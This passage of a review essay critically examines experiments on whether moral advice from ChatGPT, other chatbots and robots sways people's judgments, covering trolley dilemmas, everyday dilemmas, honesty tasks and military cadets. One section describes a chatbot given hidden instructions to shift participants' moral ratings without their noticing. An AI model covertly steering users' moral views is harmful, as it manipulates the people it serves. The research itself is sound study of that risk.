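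Participants were more willing to see the advice's influence on others. Only 67% thought the other participants would have made the same judgments without it. Most (79%) also considered themselves more ethical than the others, which can't be true of that many people if they were comparing themselves with the average participant.

### A comparison group without advice

Everyone in that experiment got advice, so it can't show whether the advice to sacrifice the one person, the advice against it, or both influenced people. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports a similar study in Japan that included a group without advice. Of the 111 people in this group, 50.5% accepted the sacrifice in the switch case and 22.5% in the footbridge case. Another 1,814 people each answered one of four questions after reading advice written by GPT-4, which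 Ikeda credited to either ChatGPT or an expert.

In the switch case, people's answers shifted toward whichever option the advice favored. In the footbridge case, the advice made no significant difference. This is the reverse of the American pattern. Ikeda suggests that logical advice may have little effect on a decision driven by negative emotions, and that it may be particularly hard to change how Japanese people feel about pushing someone.

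Culture is not the only difference between the studies, though. Ikeda describes no memory check, so the Japanese results presumably include people who had barely read the advice, whereas the American results leave out most participants. Each combination of question, adviser and advice also had only about 113 respondents. Japanese respondents who received no advice split almost evenly on the switch case but leaned heavily against the push. If Ostermaier's hunch is right, advice should have more effect in the switch case, where people were undecided.

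Ikeda also found that people who worry about making wrong decisions were more likely to change their answers, which seems to support the same hunch. But the study measured change by comparing people's answers with what they said they would have answered without advice, and the American results suggest that people are bad at judging this. Anxious people may be more easily influenced, or just more willing to admit it.

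### Advice without reasons

ChatGPT's answers contained arguments, and people might have followed the advice because they found the arguments convincing. Krügel and colleagues tested this in May 2023 with the footbridge case and two of the original answers, one on each side. Some participants read the whole answer, while others read only the sentence with the recommendation. The researchers had registered the experiment in advance and again counted only participants who could identify both the adviser and the advice, which left 1,269 people.

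The table shows the share of participants who accepted the push in both American experiments.

| Experiment and adviser | Advice to sacrifice | Advice against | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, ChatGPT, with reasons | 63% | 25% | 38 points |
| 2022, moral adviser, with reasons | 72% | 17% | 55 points |
| 2023, ChatGPT, with reasons | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| 2023, ChatGPT, no reasons | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
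| 2023, moral adviser, with reasons | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| 2023, moral adviser, no reasons | 78% | 19% | 59 points |

Removing the reasons made no significant difference for either adviser. The gaps were slightly wider without them, so the arguments probably don't explain much of the influence.

However, the arguments contained little that was new to participants. Anyone who has read the footbridge case already knows that five lives are at stake and that saving them means killing a man. A reason participants hadn't thought of, or a fact the story left out, might have had more effect.

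The table also qualifies the claim that it doesn't matter who gives the advice, because the gap is wider for the moral adviser than for ChatGPT in all three pairs of rows. In the first experiment, the difference between the two advisers narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054), and the researchers call the effects "almost the same". Their results are good evidence that people follow advice they know comes from a chatbot, but weaker evidence that they follow it as much as the moral adviser's. *AI-Powered Moral Advisors* (Ostermaier, Uhl and Krügel, 2023) summarises the team's earlier experiments on a choice between friendship and duty, in which even an algorithm based on the advice of convicted criminals influenced people about as much as an impartial human did.

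### Advice as an easy way out

Krügel and colleagues suggest that people follow advice because moral dilemmas are unpleasant and any advice offers an easy way out. On this account, people accept the recommendation first and justify it to themselves afterwards.

Their evidence is two ratings, each from 0 to 6, by people who had followed advice. When the advice came with reasons, these people gave ChatGPT less moral authority than the moral adviser (2.8 against 3.2), but found identically worded advice more plausible when it came from ChatGPT (4.3 against 3.8). The researchers think that people who couldn't justify their choice by appealing to the adviser's authority told themselves that the advice was sound.

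This may be right, but a simpler possibility is that many people in early 2023 expected little from a chatbot and rated its advice highly because it exceeded their expectations. The experiment did not measure whether the dilemma distressed anyone or the advice brought relief.

Ikeda's results on non-moral questions also fit this explanation poorly. Advice from ChatGPT made people more willing to wait a year for 100,000 yen instead of taking 90,000 yen at once, and to choose a male surgeon over a female surgeon with ten more years of experience. The first choice hardly seems like a painful dilemma people want to escape. People may generally tend to follow suggestions, especially in a survey, where they may take the advice as a hint about the expected answer.

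*Justification optional*, the version published in 2026, is more cautious than the preprint and proposes only that advice "might" offer an easy escape. The advice is also dated, because by the time of the follow-up paper ChatGPT reliably recognised the trolley problem and no longer took a side.

### Everyday dilemmas and a live chatbot

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used dilemmas that people might really take to a chatbot, unlike whether to push a man off a bridge. In one, you have agreed to sell your old laptop to your uncle for $200, and then discover that you could get $300 online.

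The researchers wanted to know whether people who change their minds have weighed the reasons in the advice or are showing moral deference, which means adopting a moral judgment because an adviser gave it. Some philosophers object to deference because it does nothing for a person's own moral understanding. The researchers ran three studies in the UK, each of which rules out some of the possible explanations.

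In the first study, 189 people read six dilemmas, each followed by four sentences of advice favouring either the altruistic or the selfish option. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but some participants believed it came from Frederick Shields, a man with a PhD in philosophy. Participants answered on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one.

People who read selfish advice answered about 13 points more selfishly than people who read altruistic advice, and it made no detectable difference whether they thought a human or a chatbot had written it. But they rated Shields as more reliable than ChatGPT (57.6 versus 51.1 out of 100). This helps reconcile these experiments with Myers and Everett's finding that people trust artificial moral advisers less than human ones, because people can say they trust an adviser less and still be influenced about as much.

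The second study, with 490 people, let participants form an opinion of the chatbot first. They answered the laptop dilemma or one about a used car, and then asked "AdviceAI" two questions of their own. AdviceAI was GPT-4o with hidden instructions to give some participants useful advice and the rest advice that only looked useful. When one participant asked how to deal with lazy teammates, the chatbot suggested daily interpretive dance sessions and at least three varieties of potted plants.

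AdviceAI then appeared to advise them on the original dilemma, and they answered it again. Although the conversation was live, the researchers had taken this advice from the first study, so everyone read the same text whatever they thought of the adviser.

Before this final advice, participants rated the useful adviser at 38 and the useless one at −33, on a scale from −50 to 50. Yet the useless adviser was just as persuasive. According to the paper's statistical model, selfish advice moved people about 18 points towards the selfish option in both groups. Altruistic advice moved people towards the altruistic option by 6 points when it came from the useful adviser and 11 when it came from the useless one. That difference could be due to chance.

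The final advice was sensible, so it improved the useless adviser's reputation, which complicates the comparison. That adviser's rating rose to about 1, still 30 points below the useful adviser's. If people were deferring to advisers with a good record, a gap that large should have affected how far they moved, though the study was too small to rule out a modest effect.

### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons

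The second study did not show whether people agreed with the reasons in the final advice or would have accepted any recommendation that looked sensible. Landes and colleagues' third study, with 663 people, tested this by varying the reasons. AdviceAI gave everyone useful answers to their own questions and then recommended the selfish option.

One group read the same reasons as before. A second read a bare recommendation, padded to a similar length with a neutral summary of the dilemma. A third read absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel unappreciated if sold for only $200. The bare recommendation should be less persuasive than the reasoned one if people weigh the reasons, but about as persuasive if they simply defer to the advice.

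The bare recommendation moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option, while absurd reasons moved them about 7 points away from it. Good reasons were not significantly more persuasive than none. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to advice if it seems good enough, and stop deferring if they spot something obviously wrong. The researchers had not predicted that absurd reasons would backfire, and ask readers to treat that result with caution.

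The study shows that a recommendation without reasons can move people, but it is less clear that good reasons add nothing. The reported averages imply that advice with good reasons moved people by about 10 points, 3 more than the bare recommendation. A rough calculation from the paper's statistics suggests that the true difference could be anywhere from −1 to 7 points, so good reasons might add nothing or might double the effect of the bare recommendation.

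A bare recommendation could also prompt people to look for reasons themselves. The padding described the online offer as a "new opportunity", which may have reminded some readers of the extra $100. Anyone who changed their mind because of the money would be weighing a reason, even though the advice didn't present it as one. Researchers could test for this by asking people to write down their thoughts before and after reading the recommendation.

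No group answered twice without advice, so part of the 7-point shift could also be ordinary drift between the first and second answers. But drift can't easily explain why people moved one way after a bare recommendation and the other way after absurd reasons. Another advantage of the before-and-after design over the trolley experiments is that the researchers excluded very few people. In the third study, they removed 25 of 688 for failing an attention check.

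Participants largely denied that AdviceAI had affected their answers, and rejected the idea that its recommendation was itself a reason to change them. In this respect they resembled the people in the trolley experiments. The AdviceAI participants reported rethinking their answers more after reading good reasons than after reading none, but their answers did not move significantly further.

### Advice for and against the sacrifice

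*What Should (A)I Do?*, a dissertation by Wolff (2026) at the University of Regensburg, tests advice on sacrificial dilemmas and reports that only one kind worked. In the first of its four studies, 1,168 people, mostly students, faced nine dilemmas adapted from Greene's research. Some got advice from an AI, some got the same advice from a supposed moral expert, and some got none. The advice came with a short explanation and favoured either the deontological or the utilitarian option, chosen at random for each dilemma.

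Deontological advice raised the odds of a deontological answer by 75% when it came from the AI and by 78% when it came from the expert. Wolff's estimates imply that in a typical dilemma, about 42% of people would choose the deontological option without advice and about 56% would after deontological advice. Utilitarian advice from either source barely changed the odds.

Wolff's explanation is that people readily accept advice that fits a social norm and resist advice that goes against one. The results also fit the possibility that any advice makes people more cautious, and that both kinds also pull people towards the option they recommend. These two effects would add up for deontological advice and cancel out for utilitarian advice. Adding a group that read a neutral comment on each dilemma would help to separate the explanations, because the existing comparison group read nothing extra.

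The word "deontological" is also misleading for some of the questions. Three of the nine dilemmas had no moral content, although the dissertation calls them all sacrificial. Wolff dropped one of these, about a computer, because over 90% of people gave the same answer. The main result still includes the other two, one about choosing between a train and a bus and one about taking a scenic route, and neither has an option that honours a moral duty. Analysing only the moral dilemmas would better test the explanation about norms.

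This conflicts with the American trolley experiments. When ChatGPT or the moral adviser favoured the sacrifice, between 63% and 78% of the Americans accepted the push, far more than in most surveys without advice, so utilitarian advice seems to have influenced them strongly. The memory check may have inflated that result, and Wolff describes no such check. Wolff's participants also answered several different dilemmas, and advice may have less effect on some of those than on the footbridge case.

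The first study also offers some support for the idea that advice gives people an easy way out of a dilemma. With advice, people found the hardest dilemmas easier and felt less responsible for their decisions in milder ones. Both effects were modest, but this study at least measured how people felt about the decision.

Wolff's other three studies extend the comparison between advisers. In everyday dilemmas, both selfish and altruistic advice influenced people, as it did in the study by Landes and colleagues. When people saw conflicting advice from an AI and a human side by side, they had no general preference between the two and decided based on the content of the advice and how helpful they found it. This is a stronger test than showing each person one adviser, because people sometimes judge a machine differently when they can compare it directly with a human. In the last study, advice led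 people to reverse decisions they had already made, especially utilitarian decisions in sacrificial dilemmas.

### Five minutes of persuasion, two weeks later

In the experiments so far, people read prepared advice and answered soon afterward. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss moral questions with a chatbot and checked two weeks later whether any effect remained.

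The 53 participants, recruited at the University of Hong Kong, rated the immorality of eight fairly minor acts from 1 to 9, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, or a player passing the ball only to his friends. After each of four ratings, the participant spent five minutes discussing the act with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to change the rating. The chatbot argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. After the other four, participants chatted about neutral topics, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

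Participants rated each act again right after the conversation, and 47 of them rated the acts once more 14 to 16 days later. Only 26 of these 47 had had a conversation in which the chatbot argued for strictness, because the others had not given a low enough rating.

| Conversation | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
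| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral topic (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues claim that the effects grew stronger during the two weeks. The averages did move slightly further, but the last two ratings did not differ significantly for either leniency (p = 0.69) or strictness (p > 0.99), so the table shows at most that the effects lasted. They base their claim on larger standardised effect sizes at the follow-up, but comparing effect sizes does not test whether the ratings changed.

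Even that is doubtful because of regression to the mean. A rating reflects partly what someone generally thinks and partly their mood at the time or chance. People who give an act an 8 are more likely than usual to be in a severe mood, so their next rating will tend to be lower even if nobody tries to persuade them. Similarly, low ratings will tend to rise. The chatbot always argued in these directions, so regression would look like successful persuasion. The steady average after neutral conversations doesn't rule this out, because falling high ratings and rising low ones would cancel out.

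Teng and colleagues recognised the problem and analysed the high and low ratings from the neutral condition separately. Immediately after the conversation, neither set of ratings had changed significantly, while the ratings that the chatbot had tried to change had shifted. This is reasonable evidence of an immediate effect, although the comparison for leniency was only just significant (p = 0.045).

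In the two weeks before the follow-up, the high ratings in the neutral condition fell significantly without any persuasion, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted, but the difference between the two sets of ratings must have narrowed. Suppose the chatbot lowered a rating by 0.5 and it stayed there, while a similar rating in the neutral condition later fell by 0.3. The chatbot's effect would then have shrunk from 0.5 to 0.2.

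Those two numbers are invented, and the real effect at two weeks could be larger or smaller. The researchers would need to compare the first and last ratings in the separate groups to estimate it, but the paper does not report that test. The two-week comparison for strictness involved only about 20 people and was inconclusive.

Discussing any act for five minutes might also make an extreme rating more moderate, even if the chatbot took no side. The conversations on neutral topics, such as cats and dogs, can't show whether this happened. A better experiment would have everyone discuss the acts and would randomly choose which way the chatbot argued, so that it sometimes tried to raise a rating that was already high. Regression and moderation would then shift ratings away from the chatbot's position as often as toward it.

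Participants rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots as about equally likeable and convincing, from which Teng and colleagues infer that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them. The ratings are weak evidence for this, since someone can notice that a chatbot is arguing for a position and still like it. The persuasive chatbot had little consistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish the acts. The overall effect was small straight after the conversation and undetectable two weeks later.

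## Experiments on moral conversation with robots

A robot can sit opposite someone, look at them and tell them that they are wrong, which might make its views harder to dismiss than a chatbot's text on a screen. Most of the robot experiments are smaller than the chatbot ones, though, and in many of them people saw the robot only in a video or a drawing.

### Talking with Immanuel

HERA's programmers use a robot head called Immanuel, which can move its head, eyes and jaw. In *Discussions About Lying With An Ethical Reasoning Robot* (Lindner, Wächter and Bentzen, 2017), people talked with Immanuel about whether a lie was permissible in a particular situation. Immanuel first expressed doubt about the answer, then disagreed with the participant's view, then asked for reasons.

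Participants who tended towards utilitarian judgments began the conversation more certain of their view than those who tended towards deontological ones, but this difference had disappeared by the end. The utilitarian participants may have lost confidence, or the others may have gained it. The robot's disagreement may have caused the change, but having to explain a view to a person, or on paper, might have the same effect. Some participants in each group argued for the lie and others against it, so their general leaning predicted their view of this case poorly.

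Wächter and Lindner ran their 2018 experiment as a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a hidden person operates a robot that participants believe acts by itself. Each of 30 students sat on a sofa facing the robot, Immanuel, in its armchair, while the experimenter sat out of sight behind the student and triggered the robot's recorded lines. The experimenter also pretended to wake the robot by wishing it good morning.

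Immanuel said that some of its robot colleagues, who had arms and legs, had faced difficult situations at work. It described four:

- A robot in a coal mine can divert a runaway train, killing one miner instead of four. This is the story that Malle and Scheutz used online.
- A robot looking after an elderly man with a weak heart can tell him, falsely, that it will go to the junkyard unless he exercises and eats better.
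- A robot that donates its owner's change to an orphanage receives €10 too much from a cashier. It can donate the extra money too, but the cashier will have to make up the loss.
- A robot babysitter can let a ten-year-old watch a film that the parent has forbidden.

After each story, Immanuel asked what the colleague should do, revealed what it had done, and asked whether that was wrong. The students then rated the colleague's blame from 0 to 100 on a questionnaire. The table gives the results for the option in each story that Wächter and Lindner count as utilitarian.

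| Utilitarian option | Students who preferred it | Median blame for it | Median blame for the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divert the train | 24 of 30 | 30 | 50 |
| Lie to the man | 16 of 30 | 35 | 10 |
| Donate the extra money | 3 of 30 | 70 | 0 |
| Allow the film | 2 of 30 | 80 | 0 |

Only the differences for the money and the film were significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In the mine dilemma, the students seemed to blame the robot more for doing nothing, which fits the human-robot asymmetry. But only about 15 students rated each option, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

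Wächter and Lindner then added up the median blame scores. A robot that always took the utilitarian option would receive 215 points of blame, while one that followed familiar rules against lying and causing harm would receive 60. They conclude that rules or values may suit a companion robot better than utilitarian calculation.

However, no student judged a robot that was utilitarian in all four stories, and 150 of the 215 points come from the money and the film, where a utilitarian probably would not choose the options scored. Donating the extra €10 takes it from a cashier who has to replace it, and Wächter and Lindner accept that one could see the net effect as zero. Letting the child watch the film provides a pleasant evening, but it might also frighten the child and damage the parent's trust in the robot. A utilitarian robot that returned the money and respected the parent's wishes, but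 still lied to the man and diverted the train, would total 65 points, almost the same as the rule-follower.

They also describe a robot that ranks values such as conformity and benevolence and would collect between 40 and 65 points. This result is less impressive than it looks, because they derived the ranking from the same blame ratings they used to score the robot.

The students' reasons are more informative than the totals. In the mine story, they mostly compared the numbers of deaths, though some said that diverting the train meant actively killing the single miner, and two worried about the psychological effect on the robot. For the film, they talked about following instructions, the parent's rights and the film's age rating, but nobody mentioned the child's happiness. For the money, they most often mentioned the harm to the cashier. These reasons support Wächter and Lindner's more modest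 claim that the trolley problem is a poor guide to what people want from a robot in the home.

### A robot that sounds unsure

Immanuel described its colleagues' choices but gave no verdict of its own. Stellmach and Lindner had it give one in their 2018 pilot study, *Perception of an Uncertain Ethical Reasoning Robot*. Eighty people watched a video in which Immanuel explained the footbridge case and said that it would push the man. It spoke fluently in one version, while in the other it spoke slowly, kept moving its eyes and head, and added "hm" and "probably" to its answer.

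The median blame was 4 out of 5 for both versions, and the difference in ratings narrowly missed significance. Stellmach and Lindner then excluded the 27 people who had already heard of trolley problems, reasoning that they might have made up their minds without listening closely. Among the other 53, the median was 5 for the hesitant robot and 3.5 for the confident one (p = 0.029). This is weak evidence, because the test was one-sided and the usual two-sided test would give about 0.06. The researchers also seem to have decided on the exclusion after the full sample missed significance.

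A second experiment by Stellmach and Lindner (2019) suggested that people blamed the hesitant robot more because it seemed more human. That would fit Malle and Scheutz's finding that people judged a humanoid robot much as they judged a person. Another possible explanation, from the pilot study, is that a robot that pauses seems to have thought about the consequences, and people blame deliberate harm more than impulsive harm.

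Hesitation had little effect on how people judged the push itself. In the pilot study, 73% called it wrong after watching the confident robot and 77% after watching the hesitant one. The results apply only to a robot that makes an unpopular choice, since 66 of the 80 participants said they would not push the man. People might have liked the hesitant robot better than the confident one if both had refused to push.

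### Advising the person at the switch

A robot could also leave the decision to a human and only give advice. The human-robot asymmetry makes it hard for designers to decide what the robot should recommend. Advising the repairman to do nothing might protect him from blame, but advising him to divert the train would match what people expect a robot to do.

Starr, Malle and Williams (2021), in *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, tested this online with an illustrated version of the mine story. The repairman asks a human or robot assistant for an opinion, and the assistant recommends either diverting the train or leaving it alone. The researchers recruited 555 people but excluded, among others, those who thought it made no sense to blame a robot (39% of the robot group) and those who objected to blaming anyone for giving advice. This left 71 to 77 people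 in each of the four groups.

| Assistant and advice | Average blame (0–10) |
|---|---|
| Human, divert the train | 3.3 |
| Human, leave it alone | 3.4 |
| Robot, divert the train | 4.2 |
| Robot, leave it alone | 5.3 |

Starr and colleagues conclude that people prefer a robot to recommend what they would expect it to do itself, which is to divert the train. The blame ratings lean slightly that way. However, the data were only 1.35 times as likely if the robot's advice affected how much people blamed it as if it didn't, and the researchers treat any ratio below 3 as inconclusive.

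The evidence from trust is stronger. People trusted assistants who recommended diverting the train more than those who recommended leaving it alone (4.7 against 3.9 out of 7), whether the assistant was a robot or a human. But most people favour diverting the train, and Myers and Everett found that people trust advisers who agree with them, so the difference in trust may have nothing to do with what people expect of robots in particular.

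It is more surprising that a human assistant got no credit for recommending inaction, since people often excuse a human who does nothing at the switch. Starr and colleagues suggest that people sympathise with someone who can't bring himself to kill a miner, but that an adviser has less of an excuse because he doesn't have to do the killing. This fits Komatsu and colleagues' explanation of the asymmetry.

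Participants also trusted robots in some ways more than in others, a difference that a question about general trust would have missed. They rated a robot that recommended diverting the train as more capable and reliable than a human who gave the same advice (5.2 vs. 4.7). But whatever the advice, they rated robots as less ethical and sincere than humans (3.7 vs. 4.5).

### Appeals to honesty and duty

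Starr's participants only said what they thought of an adviser. *Robots as Moral Advisors* (2021), by Kim, Wen and colleagues, tested whether a robot could make people behave more honestly. In the study, 199 online workers threw a virtual die in private and were asked to report the first number. The bonus rose in steps of $0.20, from $0.10 for a 1 to $0.90 for a 5, and a 6 paid nothing. Nobody could tell whether a particular worker had lied, but if everyone were honest, about a sixth should report a 5.

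NAO, a small humanoid robot, explained the game in a video. For three of the four groups it then added a sentence of advice based on an ethical theory:

- The deontological advice was that cheating for a bigger bonus is morally wrong.
- The advice from virtue ethics, which is about a person's character, was that cheating would make the participant a cheater.
- The advice from Confucian role ethics, which is about living up to one's roles in relation to other people, was that a good member of the online workers' community would not cheat at the others' expense.

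| Advice | Share who reported a 5 |
|---|---|
| None | 35% |
| Deontological | 38% |
| Virtue ethics | 48% |
| Confucian role ethics | 43% |

Many people in every group evidently lied, and none of the advice made a significant difference. Kim and colleagues had expected the appeal to character to work better than the plain rule, because earlier research with human speakers found that "don't be a cheater" prevented more cheating than "don't cheat". They suggest that such an appeal may backfire when it comes from a robot. That is possible, but they didn't compare the robot with a human adviser, and the increase from 35% to 48% could be due to chance.

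They also see preliminary evidence that the deontological advice was relatively effective. It did better than the other two kinds of advice but slightly worse than no advice. With about 50 people in each group, a rough calculation suggests that the deontological advice could have reduced the share of 5s by as much as 16 percentage points or increased it by as much as 21.

The group without advice had also heard a moral appeal, because NAO warned everyone that the bonus money came from a pool shared with the next participant, so cheating would leave less for that person. People who were willing to cheat after hearing this may not have been open to persuasion by one more sentence. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what a robot could achieve with people who had not yet thought about who would lose money if they cheated.

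A related team had slightly more success with a duller task. In *Comparing Strategies for Robot Communication of Role-Grounded Moral Norms* (Wen, Kim and colleagues, 2021), 316 people across four online experiments counted the articles, such as "the" and "a", in two passages from an 1847 book. Between the passages, NAO gave some participants a norm-based reminder that accepting payment obliged them to provide good data. It gave others a role-based reminder that a good paid research participant helps researchers by providing good data, and gave the rest no reminder.

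Only the role-based reminder had any short-term effect, although Wen and colleagues had expected the norm-based one to have more. In one experiment, participants filled in a questionnaire about their attitudes to careful work just before their second count, and the role-based reminder made that count more accurate. In another, participants did the second count before the questionnaire, and the role-based reminder improved their attitudes to careful work. The researchers infer that appeals to a role work when people get a chance to reflect on the role or practise it, as Confucian ethics would suggest.

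This idea does not fit all four experiments. In a third experiment, people also filled in the questionnaire just before the second count, and the role-based reminder did not clearly improve their accuracy. The researchers also ran about 16 comparisons across outcomes and experiments, so one or two positive results might occur by chance. The result for attitudes came from only 48 people, divided among three groups.

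### A question that weakens a norm

A robot may influence people's moral views even when it isn't trying to. Jackson and Williams, in *On Perceived Social and Moral Agency in Natural Language Capable Robots* (2019), give the example of someone who orders a robot to "break her phone" when it is unclear whose phone they mean. The robot asks whether it should break Shauna's phone or Leah's. The dialogue software of the time asked for clarification as soon as it detected an ambiguity, before checking whether the order was acceptable. The question therefore suggests that the robot is willing to break a phone, even if its programming would prevent it from ever doing so.

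In one set of experiments, people rated how permissible a wrongful act was, read or watched a conversation in which a robot asked a clarifying question about it, and then rated the act again. A comparison group saw a conversation with the same structure about a harmless request. The question about the wrongful act led people to think that the robot considered the act more permissible, and to rate it as more permissible themselves.

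The comparison group makes this better evidence of influence than most of the robot studies provide. The robot neither argued for the act nor recommended it. However, Jackson and Williams point out that they did not test a human asking the same question. A colleague asking which phone to break might make breaking phones seem just as acceptable.

A robot can avoid the problem by refusing before it asks for details, but the wording of the refusal also matters. In another of their studies, people found a blunt refusal too harsh when the request was mildly wrong, and a polite refusal not harsh enough when the request was seriously wrong.

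### Three months with an adviser

Most of these encounters lasted a few minutes, with a robot that participants had never met. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied 62 US military cadets who worked with an adviser for three months as part of a course. Forty-one cadets, chosen at random, had a humanoid robot as their adviser, and the other 21 had a human. Both kinds of adviser did the same tasks, such as gathering intelligence and checking targets, in a simulated command centre.

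After the last simulation, the cadets faced a dilemma about a war, with five possible answers:

| Answer | Approximate total deaths |
|---|---|
| 1. Sacrifice all the soldiers, save all the civilians | 6 million |
| 2. Sacrifice most of the soldiers, save most of the civilians | 6 million |
| 3. Balance the sacrifice between soldiers and civilians | 5 million |
| 4. Sacrifice most of the civilians, save most of the soldiers | 5 million |
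| 5. Sacrifice all the civilians, save all the soldiers | 4 million |

A scale like this can show when a cadet moves partway towards the advice, which a yes-or-no trolley question would miss. About 61% of the cadets started with one of the three middle answers.

The cadets answered once without advice. They then read their adviser's recommendation to minimise total deaths, which favours answer 5, and answered again. Finally, they read the same adviser's recommendation to minimise civilian deaths, which favours answer 1, and answered a third time.

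After the first recommendation, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser (49%) changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human adviser (48%). The median answer rose from 2 to 3 in both groups. After the second recommendation, 18 of the 20 cadets who had changed their answer with the robot changed it again, as did all 10 who had done so with the human. Six other cadets changed their answer for the first time. Every change after the second recommendation was towards saving civilians.

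Tossell and colleagues conclude that robots can influence moral judgments as effectively as humans. The two percentages are close, but the groups were so small that the true difference could be up to about 25 percentage points in either direction. The researchers planned to test whether the two advisers' effects were similar enough to count as equivalent, but they report no result. The study therefore gives no sign that the robot was less persuasive, but it does not show that the two were equally persuasive.

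The study also had no group that answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answer because someone asked them again. Repeated questioning can't easily explain why nearly all the changes followed the recommendations, but it makes the size of the effect uncertain.

The fixed order of the recommendations also makes the second change hard to interpret. Tossell and colleagues call this change a "moral rebound", in which people go along with an adviser for a while and then reassert their own values. But the adviser had just told the cadets to move in that direction, so they may only have been following the latest advice.

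The final answers fit this simpler explanation quite well. Of the 30 cadets who changed their answer after the first recommendation, 16 returned to their original answer and 14 did not. The researchers describe the 14 as having integrated the new advice into a lasting change. But in the whole study, only one cadet ended up more willing to sacrifice civilians than at the start, while 19 ended up less willing. So almost nobody kept the effect of the first recommendation, and many moved past their starting point in the direction of the second. To separate a rebound from simple compliance, the researchers could have given half the cadets the recommendations in the opposite order. They could also have asked some cadets to answer again after the first recommendation without a second one.

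### How the cadets explained their answers

The cadets' reasons changed along with the advice. After the first recommendation, 29 mentioned minimising deaths or completing the mission, and 20 mentioned protecting civilians. After the second, the numbers were 17 and 35, and more cadets also said soldiers had signed up for the risks of war. Some tried to compromise after the first recommendation. One cadet chose an answer with fewer deaths but stopped short of answer 5, because killing only civilians would have felt monstrous.

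Hardly any cadets said they were just following their adviser. Tossell and colleagues infer that the advice changed how cadets weighed the considerations, rather than making them obey blindly. They may be right, but people in the chatbot experiments also tended to deny that advice had affected them, even when it clearly had. A cadet who made a choice because the robot advised it could still have given the number of deaths as the reason.

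Several cadets doubted that the robot was fit to give moral advice. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Nobody raised this doubt about the human adviser, though one cadet called him an idiot and another could not remember who the adviser was. The paper reports that mentions of trust fell significantly after the second recommendation, but the drop from 11 cadets to 6 is too small to be significant on the test the researchers used.

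Tossell and colleagues suggest that cadets handled a robot's advice more analytically than a human's, with more attention to numbers, but the data hardly support this. After the first recommendation, 49% of the robot group and 43% of the human group gave reasons about minimising deaths or the mission. After the second, 22% of the robot group and 38% of the human group did so.

They also suggest that working closely with a machine encourages utilitarian thinking, and cite a 2023 study by Eich and colleagues in which people collaborating with an industrial robot were more likely to favour the greater good over a strict moral rule. The cadets' first answers, given after three months with their adviser but before any advice on the dilemma, don't show this effect. They averaged 2.35 in the robot group and 2.20 in the human group. The difference was not significant, though a study of this size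 could miss a modest effect.

### What a body adds

The cadets knew their robot well but read its moral advice as text, so the experiment compared written advice from a familiar robot and a familiar human. It shows that people will take a robot's moral advice seriously after working with it, but it doesn't show that the robot's face or voice made the advice more persuasive. Tossell and colleagues acknowledge that spoken advice might have had a different effect.

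Measuring the effect of a robot's body requires comparing the same machine with and without one. *Trusting the Moral Judgments of a Robot* (2023) comes closest to this, with an experiment on Delphi, an AI system trained to answer moral questions. Delphi appeared either as a humanlike robot or as a web page, and participants questioned it to judge whether it was morally competent and whether they could trust it.

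Participants rated both versions highly for moral competence and trustworthiness, but faulted both because Delphi could not justify its judgments. They also had little intention of relying on such a system. Giving Delphi a body evidently solved neither problem. Aharoni's participants were also reluctant to ask a chatbot for moral advice.

Despite the complaint about justifications, removing the reasons from advice in the chatbot experiments made little difference to how far people followed it. People may want reasons from a moral adviser and still be influenced without them. The Delphi experiment can't settle this, because it measured what people thought of the adviser rather than whether their own moral views changed.

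Some evidence suggests that a robot's physical presence affects behaviour. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the mere presence of a robot head made people more honest. Their own robot, which appeared only on video, had no detectable effect. But the robot head may have made people more honest by making them feel watched, which has little to do with moral argument. The two experiments also differed in other ways, so comparing them can't show that physical presence caused the difference in results.

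Immanuel was physically present in the 2018 study, but no group heard the same four stories without it. The stories were also about other robots, so the students still had to imagine the machines they were judging. Wächter and Lindner warn that their results may not be directly comparable with those from the online studies of the mine story. The samples and the conversation around the story were different.

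So far, these experiments have not shown that a robot's body makes its moral arguments more convincing. A better experiment would give everyone the same argument about the same dilemma, delivered by a robot in the room, by the same robot on video, by a voice alone or as text. It would record people's judgments before and after, and include a group that answered twice with no argument in between. The voice-only group is needed because a talking robot has both a voice and a body, which a text chatbot lacks, and people might attribute the effect of the voice to the body.

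## Arguments for and against machines that guide moral choices

Years before ChatGPT's release, some philosophers proposed machines that would deliberately influence people's moral judgments for their own good. They disagreed about whether such a machine should recommend an answer or only ask questions.

### An adviser that applies the user's own values

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, argue that people often fall short of their own standards because they lack time or information, or because bias and mood distort their judgment. For example, someone who cares about the environment may still put a paper cup in the wrong bin because they don't know what it is made of or where the rubbish goes. A machine could gather the facts and tell users which option they ought to choose, given their own principles.

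"The Artificial Moral Advisor", by Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu, models its adviser on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact and is impartial, unemotional and consistent. Firth's observer would reach the same verdict for everyone, but the adviser's verdict would depend on the user's own principles. People who can't state their principles could answer questions about various situations, and the machine would work out their rules from the answers. Or they could choose a ready-made version, such as one set up by Catholic experts for people who want to be good Catholics.

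In the trolley cases, the adviser would tell a strict utilitarian to pull the lever and push the man, but would tell a believer in double effect only to pull the lever. This isn't much help, because such a machine would be best at looking up facts, and the trolley story already includes all of them.

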